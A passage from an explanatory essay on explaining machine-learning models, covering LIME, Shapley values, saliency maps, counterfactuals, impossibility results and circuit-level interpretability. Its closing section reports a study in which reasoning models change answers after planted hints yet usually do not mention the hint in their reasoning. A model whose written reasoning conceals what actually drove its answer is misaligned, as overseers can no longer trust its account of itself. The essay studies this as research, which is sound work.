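| Saliency (gradient) | How fast would the score change if one feature changed very slightly? | 1.2 for *D*, −0.08 for *R* |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have led to approval? | 5,400 euros less debt, or a rent of 630 euros instead of 1,000 |

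All four answers are correct, but someone who read only one could easily mistake it for an answer to one of the other questions.

### Imitating the model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any model that people can run. To explain one output, LIME

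1. makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph;
2. runs the model on every copy;
3. gives more weight to the copies that are closer to the original;
4. fits a simple formula to the results, using only as many features as a person can take in.

If *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *z* an altered copy, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

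Σ *w*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², where *w*(*z*) = exp(−distance(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

The number σ sets how far "nearby" extends. Suppose we keep the applicant's rent fixed and try debt ratios of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. The network returns scores of 0.298, 0.358 and 0.418, and a straight line with a slope of 1.2 fits them perfectly. If we try 0.05, 0.30 and 0.55 instead, the scores are 0.153, 0.358 and 0.658. The best line has a slope of about 1.0 and misses all three points. Babic and Cohen point out that no mathematical rule determines how wide the neighbourhood should be or which formulas count as simple.

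Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no straight line will be faithful to it, although LIME can measure and report how badly the line fits. The altered copies of the input may also fail to reveal what the model relies on. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, greying out one patch after another won't show that it uses the tint of the whole picture.

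### Dividing up the score

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the best-known version for machine learning, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the players are the model's input features, and the winnings are the difference between the output being explained and an average output.

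For a simple case, compare the applicant with one ordinary borrower who has *D* = 0.10, *R* = 5 and a score of 0.09. The gap to explain is 0.358 − 0.09 = 0.268. We can turn the ordinary borrower into the applicant one feature at a time, in either order:

| Order | Change due to *D* | Change due to *R* |
|---|---|---|
| *D* first, then *R* | 0.09 → 0.23, or 0.140 | 0.23 → 0.358, or 0.128 |
| *R* first, then *D* | 0.138 → 0.358, or 0.220 | 0.09 → 0.138, or 0.048 |
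| Average | 0.180 | 0.088 |

A heavy debt does more damage when the rent is also high, so whichever feature comes second gets more of the blame. Averaging over the orders removes this accident. For *M* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. With eighty features there are about 6 × 10²³ such sets, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample.

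Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the output, Shapley values, has three attractive properties. The credits add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes *v* as given, so Shapley values still depend on what people decide it means for a feature to be unknown. Most models can't run with a blank, so something has to stand in for the missing value.

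### Income and postcode

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a tiny example that shows how much depends on this choice. Call its two features income, *x*₁, and postcode, *x*₂. Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and in this town they always match, so everyone in the richer postcode has a high income and nobody else does. The model ignores the postcode entirely:

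*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁

An applicant with feature values (1, 1) receives an output of 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two features.

One way to fill in a missing feature is to draw it from the whole population, whatever we know about the other feature. This breaks the correlation. The other way is to draw it only from people who share the known feature, which respects the correlation. The two ways differ in a single cell:

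| What we know | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode is 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both are 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the correlation broken, learning the postcode never moves the expected output. Income adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so

φ(income) = (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5

φ(postcode) = (0 + 0) / 2 = 0

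With the correlation respected, whichever feature comes first tells us everything. Income adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, and the same is true of the postcode:

φ(income) = (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25

φ(postcode) = (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The correlation-breaking version shows whether the model used the postcode, and here it did not. The correlation-respecting version shows whether the postcode carries information about the model's output, which it does. A regulator who took the 0.25 as evidence that the bank had fed postcodes into its formula would be accusing the bank falsely. The correlation-respecting version would also give income and postcode 0.25 each if the model used only the postcode, so a regulator cannot use it to distinguish the lawful model from the suspicious one.

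Janzing and colleagues conclude that breaking the correlation is right, because an explanation should concern what the program does with its inputs. But this requires running the model on people who do not exist, such as someone with a high income in the poor postcode. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose, and they tested this on two problems.

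In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression on loan records from LendingClub, a lending website. They ranked each applicant's features by two kinds of Shapley value, one that breaks the correlations between features and one that keeps them. They then replaced the features one by one with their average values, to simulate an applicant acting on the explanation. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking that broke correlations, because the other ranking led to some changes in features that the model hardly used.

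The other problem was finding the genes that determine how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes to simulate a response that depended on 40 of them. Here the correlation-respecting values recovered more of the 40. The trained model had somewhat arbitrarily picked one gene from each group of similar ones, but a biologist would want to know about the whole group.

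So "SHAP value" can refer to two useful quantities. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in a way that respects correlations between inputs, but they approximated it by breaking those correlations because that is easier to compute, and most software still does the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both versions for predictions from US census data. If a bank reports that "the SHAP value of postcode was zero", its regulator learns very little unless the bank also says which version it computed.

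### Heatmaps and near misses

A *saliency map* colours each part of an image by how much it affected the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. The 1.2 and −0.08 for the loan network are also gradients. Another method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a blank image and fades in the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how much the pixel changed. The results add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real and blank images, so they divide up a score, as Shapley values do.

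Rudin objects that such a map shows which parts of an image the network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces nearly the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for the label "flute", since both maps mostly follow the dog's edges. Readers can't notice this when researchers publish only the map for the correct label. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation methods but share this worry about images. When a map highlights a kidney, a doctor sees a kidney, but nobody knows whether the network is responding to it or to something else in the same place.

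A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar case in which the model would have decided differently. A program searches the inputs *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) ≤ 0.20 for the one closest to the applicant's *x*. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues recommended such explanations in 2018 as a way to inform people without explaining how the model works internally.

In the loan network, reducing the debt by 5,400 euros brings the score just below 0.20, and so does finding a flat for 630 euros a month. Which change is "closest" depends on how the bank compares a euro of debt with a euro of rent. The bank could also offer a mixture, such as 2,700 euros less debt and a rent of 770 euros. A counterfactual's great advantage is that the bank can confirm it by running the model on the altered application. But it leaves out the other routes to approval, and it applies only to this model. If the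 applicant spends a year paying off the debt, the bank may have retrained the model by then.

### When explanations disagree

Data scientists often run several of these methods on the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used them at work, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They minded if the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not if only the raw numbers differed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

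Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients, on two tables of data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, each described by only seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On the photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP agreed well about large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), while two gradient methods produced almost unrelated rankings of single pixels (0.001).

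Some of this disagreement is only apparent. In the loan network, the gradient for *R* is negative because a higher ratio of income to rent would lower the applicant's score. Her Shapley value for *R* is positive because her ratio is lower than the ordinary borrower's, which raised her score. A data scientist who compared the signs would record a disagreement, but the two statements are consistent. The pattern in the tabular data suggests that this is common. The plain gradient agreed closely with a smoothed version of itself, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The first pair measures rates of change and the second measures contributions, and the strong disagreements were between the two pairs.

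Krishna and colleagues showed a second group of data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. They did not usually decide by asking which question they wanted answered.

Another response is to reduce the disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes treating the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. This may give users more consistent explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

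Even a single explanation method can give conflicting answers if the bank retrains its model. Suppose two features are nearly interchangeable, like income and postcode in the example. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on postcode. A ranking of the features by importance must then change between the two models or be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in Lean, that when features are this closely related, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. Allowing ties avoids the problem, but it would mean telling the applicant that income and postcode matter about equally and that the data cannot separate them.

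### What the numbers cannot tell you

The most natural use of an explanation is to predict what would happen if something changed. An applicant wants to know whether paying off debt would help, and a hospital wants to know whether its model would react to a watermark on an X-ray. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some of the most popular explanation methods can't be relied on for such predictions.

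Their main theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. They call a method complete if its credits add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate one-feature parts, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own part alone. Integrated Gradients and the correlation-breaking version of SHAP have both properties.

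The proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose a model uses only debt and gives the applicant a score of 0.30 and borrowers an average score of 0.20. By completeness, the credit for debt must be 0.10, whatever else is true of the model. Near the applicant's level of debt, the score could rise with debt, so that paying some off would help, or fall with debt, so that paying some off would hurt. Both models are possible because we can always bend a model's curve far from the applicant until the average is 0.20, and they produce the same explanation. Linearity extends the argument to any number of features.

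To state the result, suppose that a person reads the credit for a feature and guesses whether the model behaves in one specified way near the applicant or in another. Let *sensitivity* be the lowest chance, over all the models that behave in the first way, that the guess is right. Let *specificity* be the same for models that behave in the second way. The theorem is that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

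Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The theorem holds for every way of interpreting the credit.

It needs two assumptions. Some of the cases used to calculate the average must lie outside the neighbourhood the question is about, which is nearly always true. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to contain the bent curves, such as ordinary neural networks.

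The result does not apply to linear models, where the credit for a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows the distance can recover the weight. This may be why advice based on Shapley values was so good in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, which used logistic regression, but people can read a logistic regression without Shapley values. The result also does not apply to plain gradients, as long as the question is about a sufficiently small change. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for the correlation-respecting version of SHAP but have not proved one.

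The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tables of data and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each, picked 20 examples, and found the true answers by changing one feature at a time and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. These experiments interpreted the credits in a fairly crude way, for instance by taking a large positive credit to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output. This can be wrong, as in the loan network, where *R* has a positive credit but increasing it lowers the score. But other researchers interpret Shapley values in similar ways. Bilodeau and colleagues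 cite researchers studying clinical trials who took values close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival.

A zero can be just as misleading. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give zero to a feature that matters and more to one that doesn't. To see how a feature that matters can get zero, suppose a form has two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. The model's score is 0.2 for two yeses, 0.6 for two noes and 0 for one of each, so the average is 0.2. For a person with two yeses, learning one answer lowers the expected score from 0.2 to 0.1, and learning the other raises it back to 0.2. The Shapley value averages an answer's effect over both orders, so each answer gets (−0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0. Yet changing either answer would take the score from 0.2 to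 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it many times to find out. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether changing ten pixels of a watermark by 5 percent can move its model's output by more than 1 percent, and it knows a limit on how steeply the output can change. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. That takes little compute for most models, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

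### Fool's gold

Rudin objects more generally that any post-hoc explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agreed perfectly with what the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees with the model on 90 percent of cases is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the person reading it usually can't tell which group their case is in.

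Even an explanation that matches every output can describe the wrong computation. Rudin's example is COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. This is the same problem as in the income and postcode example. She would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

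Her argument holds for explanations that substitute for the model, but it doesn't show that every simple statement about a model is wrong. For example, "The network would have approved you with 5,400 euros less debt" is completely true of the loan network, though it leaves out nearly everything else about how the network behaves.

Babic and Cohen accept Rudin's argument and add that post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold", fail the people who receive them. They imagine a law school that uses a neural network to admit students based only on college grades and an entrance test, and explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates the network. The line matches the network near the average applicant. But a student with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires 3.4.

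LIME fits a new line for every applicant, so its defenders would say that nobody should use a line fitted to average students for a student with 175. Babic and Cohen think fitting a new line each time makes the problem worse, because a reason that changes from person to person was never the real reason. They compare it to being turned down after a date by someone who says they never date men under six feet, and who is soon seriously dating a man of five foot eight.

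I think this comparison proves too much.

When a model's score follows a curve, the slope varies from point to point, so accurate local explanations must vary too. In the loan network, an applicant with *R* = 3.4 and a debt ratio of only 0.05 has a slope of −0.3, so slightly more debt would *lower* her risk score. LIME gives the opposite explanation for the applicant with a ratio of 0.30, and both explanations are true. The bank would be insincere only if it presented either one as its general rule.

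Babic and Cohen have a stronger objection, which is that an applicant can't plan with such an explanation because she doesn't know how far it extends. They see some value in letting people run the model on different combinations of grades and test scores, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. A model's owner can also manipulate some explanations to make an unfair model look fair.

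### Finding faults

The strongest argument for post-hoc explanations is that they help developers find faults they weren't looking for. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from an online discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity. It correctly classified 94 percent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were from the atheism group. The test messages had the same pattern, so developers could not have detected the fault from the test score.

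Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar discovery about the winning entry in PASCAL VOC, an image recognition competition. Heatmaps showed that it often recognised horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse photographs. The organisers and competitors had missed this for years. Samek and Müller compare such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading its questioner's reactions. They note that a heatmap can expose the problem in a single image, whereas a test score needs many images and, in this case, would still have looked excellent.

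The criticisms above do little to weaken these cases. The developers only needed the heatmap to suggest that the watermark mattered, which they could then test by removing the watermark and running the model again. The heatmap could do this without being a complete or even a very accurate account of the model. The slope of −0.3 in the loan network would be useful in the same way, because any lender would want to know why more debt makes an applicant look safer.

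An explanation that looks wrong gives developers something to investigate, but one that looks right doesn't show that the model is sound, because it may leave out a fault. A heatmap that highlights the horse is weak evidence that the model recognises horses, and a Shapley value of zero for postcode is weak evidence that a bank's decisions don't depend on where people live.

Cinà and colleagues make the broader case for explanation methods in medicine. They concede that the methods can be unreliable and that there is no agreed ground truth for a good explanation, and they would use a readable model whenever possible. But they argue that every technology can fail, and that people should learn how. Researchers often misread p-values, the standard measure of statistical significance, but most don't see this as a reason to abandon significance tests. The comparison fits Shapley values fairly well,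 because they also have an exact definition that people often mistake for something more useful.

Cinà and colleagues also think explanations of single cases are more useful for health records than for images. A doctor who sees that a prediction depended on blood sugar and body mass index understands both measures and can compare them with what else she knows about the patient. Developers could also use explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a clinical trial. Cinà and colleagues don't want explanations to replace trials, and they warn that an explanation of a model is generally not evidence about what causes a disease.

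*Beyond Explainability*, also from 2025, puts more weight on validation. It warns that poor explanations can give people an illusion of understanding, but would still require developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. The two papers differ mostly in emphasis, since both call for thorough testing whether or not an explanation is available.

A modest claim for the bank would be one it can confirm by running the model. For example, it can tell the applicant that owing 5,400 euros less would have been enough. It should not tell her that debt was responsible for 67 percent of her excess risk, even though 0.180 is 67 percent of 0.268. That figure depends on the ordinary borrower the bank chose for comparison. If the bank had chosen one with the same debt ratio as hers, none of her excess risk would have been attributed to debt.

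## Can an explanation be checked when nobody knows the model's real algorithm?

The bank can confirm that 5,400 euros less debt would have been enough by running its model again. It is much less clear how anyone could confirm an account of how the model arrived at its score, and Robbins argued in 2025 that nobody can. A model's patterns may have no name in any human language, so an explanation has to translate them. You can't judge whether a German sentence has been correctly translated as "have a nice day" unless you know what the German words mean. Nobody knows the model's language, and anyone who did could translate it themselves, so for all we know the explanations are very bad translations.

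Durán and Jongsma reach a similar conclusion by questioning the use of a second program to explain an opaque one. A program that explains skin cancer diagnoses by the size, shape and colour of the mole may produce an appealing heatmap or decision tree but ignore important variables or group cases in a biased way. To rule this out, someone would have to make the second program transparent too, and the same question would apply to whatever they used to do that.

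### Claims that are true by construction

Buijsman finds two worries in this regress. One is that the explaining program is opaque. This is seldom true, since most of these programs don't use machine learning and people can read how they work. The other is that we may know exactly how a program produces its explanations and still not know whether they fit the model. Buijsman agrees that this is a difficulty for decision trees and linear models used to approximate the original model. But he thinks heatmaps and counterfactuals correctly describe part of the model's behaviour. If a program has searched properly for the smallest change that would alter a decision, its counterfactual is true, and nobody needs a third program to check it.

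This stops the regress, but Buijsman concedes that such methods do not make a model transparent. The heatmap of the kidney could correctly show which pixels mattered without showing whether the network had recognised a kidney, which is what the doctor wanted to know. Shapley values are also correct by construction, yet Bilodeau and colleagues proved that they can be no better than random guessing for predicting what happens when an input changes.

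People can test an explanation against the model without knowing the model's real algorithm. Decipherments can be tested in the same way. In 1952 Michael Ventris proposed that Linear B, a Bronze Age script that nobody could read, recorded an early form of Greek. The archaeologist Carl Blegen then tried Ventris's sound values on a tablet that Ventris had not used, which had drawings of pots next to the words. Beside a three-legged pot the signs read *ti-ri-po-de*, or tripods, and the words beside other pots matched the number of handles in the drawings. A wrong decipherment would be unlikely to produce these matches by chance. A model is easier to test than a clay tablet, because people can run it as often as they like and change its parts.

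Robbins could answer that Linear B turned out to be Greek, whereas a model's patterns may match no human words. If so, any readable explanation will leave something out, and tests have to measure how much. But nobody has proved that such testing must fail. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "unexplainability" among the proposed limits on AI and marks it as unproven.

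### Predicting what the model will do

The simplest test is to use an explanation to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. One wrong prediction refutes an explanation that is meant to hold for every input. A long run of correct predictions puts an upper bound on how often the explanation is wrong on similar inputs, just as a clean test record does for a model's failure rate. But an explanation can match the outputs and still describe the wrong computation, as in the dispute over COMPAS.

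Take the function called exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, *x* and *y*, is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

| | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | *x* or *y* | *x* and not *y* |
| Step 2 | *x* and *y* | *y* and not *x* |
| Output | step 1 and not step 2 | step 1 or step 2 |

The two agree on all four possible inputs, so nobody could tell from its outputs which of them a network uses.

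Researchers also test explanations by using them to predict activity inside language models. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to represent the activity of one layer as a combination of features, with only a few of the many features active at a time. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation of what activates it. Researchers then score the explanation by how accurately a language model can use it to identify where the feature is active in other passages.

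Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, scored explanations of features in language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and in copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the explanations of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The scores still carried some information, because they fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise. Many of the explanations of the random models may even have been true, since the features tended to be active on one or a few particular words, and a random network responds consistently to the same word. A high score is therefore evidence about when a feature is active, but not that the network learned the feature in training or uses it for anything.

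### Scrambling the model

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because they had made so many comparisons that a few were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study neural networks should run a similar control by applying the same analysis to a network that has learned nothing and seeing whether the analysis still produces an explanation.

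Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had already done this for heatmaps. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back. In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what the labels mean. If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, it should look very different after either change.

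Heatmaps made from plain gradients changed when the team scrambled the network's layers, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back to the pixels, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. A developer who used such a map to find out why a network had mislabelled a bird would mostly see the bird's outline.

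The bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, probably because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. But the plus and minus signs in the maps stopped being related to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, which people judging the maps by eye would have missed.

If a method draws the same map for a trained and an untrained network, the map cannot explain what training did. A method that draws different maps passes this check, but passing is much weaker evidence than failing. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of coloured dots would also pass, because different weights would give different dots.

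Failing the check may not rule a method out either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation with pictures that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed. It highlighted the right object for the trained network, and its maps for a random network looked different. When a single object fills the picture, perhaps any map will follow its outline, so the earlier failure may have been partly due to the photographs. The researchers knew which object the maps should highlight in the new pictures, but people normally don't know this.

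### Changing parts of the network

The two XOR algorithms give the same outputs, but we can tell them apart by changing an intermediate result. On the inputs (1, 1), both steps of the first algorithm give 1, so the output is 0. If we replace the result of step 2 with 0, its value for the inputs (0, 0), and let the algorithm finish, the output changes to 1. In the second algorithm, step 2 gives 0 for both pairs of inputs, so the same replacement changes nothing. If we knew which part of a network carried out step 2, we could make the replacement there and see whether the output changed.

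This kind of experiment is called an *interchange intervention*, or *patching*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used it to test three small language models on questions that take two steps to answer. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from him to the villain, Scar. Yavuz recorded the values of 12 chosen neurons while a model answered only the first step, then copied them into a run on the full question. Across the three models, the new answer began with the intermediate name, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar", in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the values of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

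That is good evidence that the chosen neurons can change the answer, but it doesn't show that they are *the* mechanism. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group made the model prefer the intermediate name, two smaller groups with no neuron in common could each do so alone.

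Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how easily an intervention can mislead. A model had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. The model needed the 12 neurons for a constant signal, not for facts about capitals. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so hardly anything changed when Yavuz gave them the values they had taken on questions about other countries.

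An intervention with no effect can also mislead. In some networks, later layers make up for a part that researchers have removed, so the output stays the same even though the part normally helps produce it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind such research, says that patching assumes that the chosen parts include every causal route to the output and that the patch does not activate a normally dormant route. Researchers often don't say whether they have reason to believe either assumption. Scale is also a problem, because most current methods explain how a model chose one word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and a long answer contains hundreds.

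### Several algorithms in one network

In the XOR experiment, we assumed we knew which part of a network carried out step 2. In practice, researchers have to find that part, and they have a lot of freedom in choosing which neurons to count as step 2 and which of those neurons' values to read as 0 or 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation would pass strict tests despite this freedom.

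The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which was small enough to search almost exhaustively. They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that could do the whole job with everything else removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved as each one predicted under interventions. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

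Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data could in principle determine its true value. By this standard, the small network's algorithm is not identifiable from these tests. Most of the explanations conflict over which operations the network performs or where it performs them.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network they trained had only one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the improvement stopped at around four functions. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They do not claim that large language models must have the same problem, but Yavuz's separate groups of neurons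 suggest that small language models have at least a version of it.

Part of the difficulty lies in how researchers map the algorithm onto the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the mapping can be of any complexity. They demonstrated this with a task in which a language model has to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Language models with random weights cannot do this task, but with a flexible enough mapping they scored 100 percent on the intervention test for an algorithm that can, because the mapping supplied what the networks lacked.

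The usual remedy is to allow only simple, linear mappings. This assumes that networks store information in a simple way, which is not always true. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also showed that linear mappings can go wrong, and its main example can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose that a language model represents a singular subject as *n* = −1 and a plural subject as *n* = +1. It writes "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when *n* is positive. Now add a neuron *g* that is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman". Because *g* has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before.

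A researcher tests the false hypothesis that a subject's gender decides between "is" and "are", using a mapping that picks out the sum *n* + *g*. For "the man" the sum is −1 − 2 = −3, and for "the woman" it is −1 + 2 = 1. To copy the woman's value into the man's sentence, the intervention raises the sum by 4, adding 2 to both *n* and *g*. This moves *n* from −1 to +1, so the model writes "the man next to the counter are". Gender seems to control the verb, even though no part of the model uses *g*.

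Another intervention would expose the mistake here, since changing *g* alone does nothing, but a researcher who had found only the sum might not think to try it. The 2026 paper reports such "parasite features" in real language models, in a grammar task like this one and in two-digit addition. Sutter and colleagues conclude that an explanation must match the model under interventions to be faithful, but that matching is not enough. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also treats the match as necessary but not sufficient, and points out that the formal definition is all or nothing, so it doesn't allow for an explanation that is roughly right.

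### Models whose algorithm is known

People can get around the missing ground truth by building a model around an algorithm they have chosen. Tracr, which researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2023, does this automatically. A person writes a short program, for example to sort a list, and Tracr calculates weights that make a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, run it. The algorithm is known because the weights come from the program instead of from training. If a method for finding algorithms attributes the sorting to a part of the network other than the one Tracr built for it, the method is wrong.

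Tracr's models are far tidier than trained ones, with a separate place for each quantity in the program and many weights of zero. InterpBench, a 2024 collection, contains more realistic networks that its makers trained to follow chosen algorithms. During training, they swapped internal values between inputs and corrected the network whenever the result differed from what the algorithm would have given. They also trained it so that parts outside the algorithm had no effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like an ordinary network's, but the algorithm is still known. TracrBench, also from 2024, added more than a hundred compiled models, some of them from programs written by a language model.

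These collections are very useful for rejecting methods. A method that cannot find a known algorithm in a small, clean network is unlikely to find an unknown one in a large network. It is harder to generalize from a method's success. InterpBench's training suppresses everything outside the chosen algorithm, so its networks lack the spare circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in ordinarily trained networks. A method could do well on InterpBench and still have no way to choose among 85 circuits that all work. In terms of Robbins's example, we can test a translator on languages we know, and a good result gives us some reason to trust the translator with a related language, but less reason with a language whose structure is completely different.

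### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can give reasons for their answers, and the newer *reasoning models* write out a long train of thought before they answer. To check whether this text is faithful, researchers plant a cause themselves. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switched to D, a second model judged whether the first model's reasoning described the hint's influence. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

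| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model of the older type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The figures show how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint when a model switched its answer. Hardly any model acknowledged the hint when it was just a user asking "Are you sure?" Models switch answers by chance in about 1 to 5 percent of cases, so a few of the switches were probably not caused by the hint.

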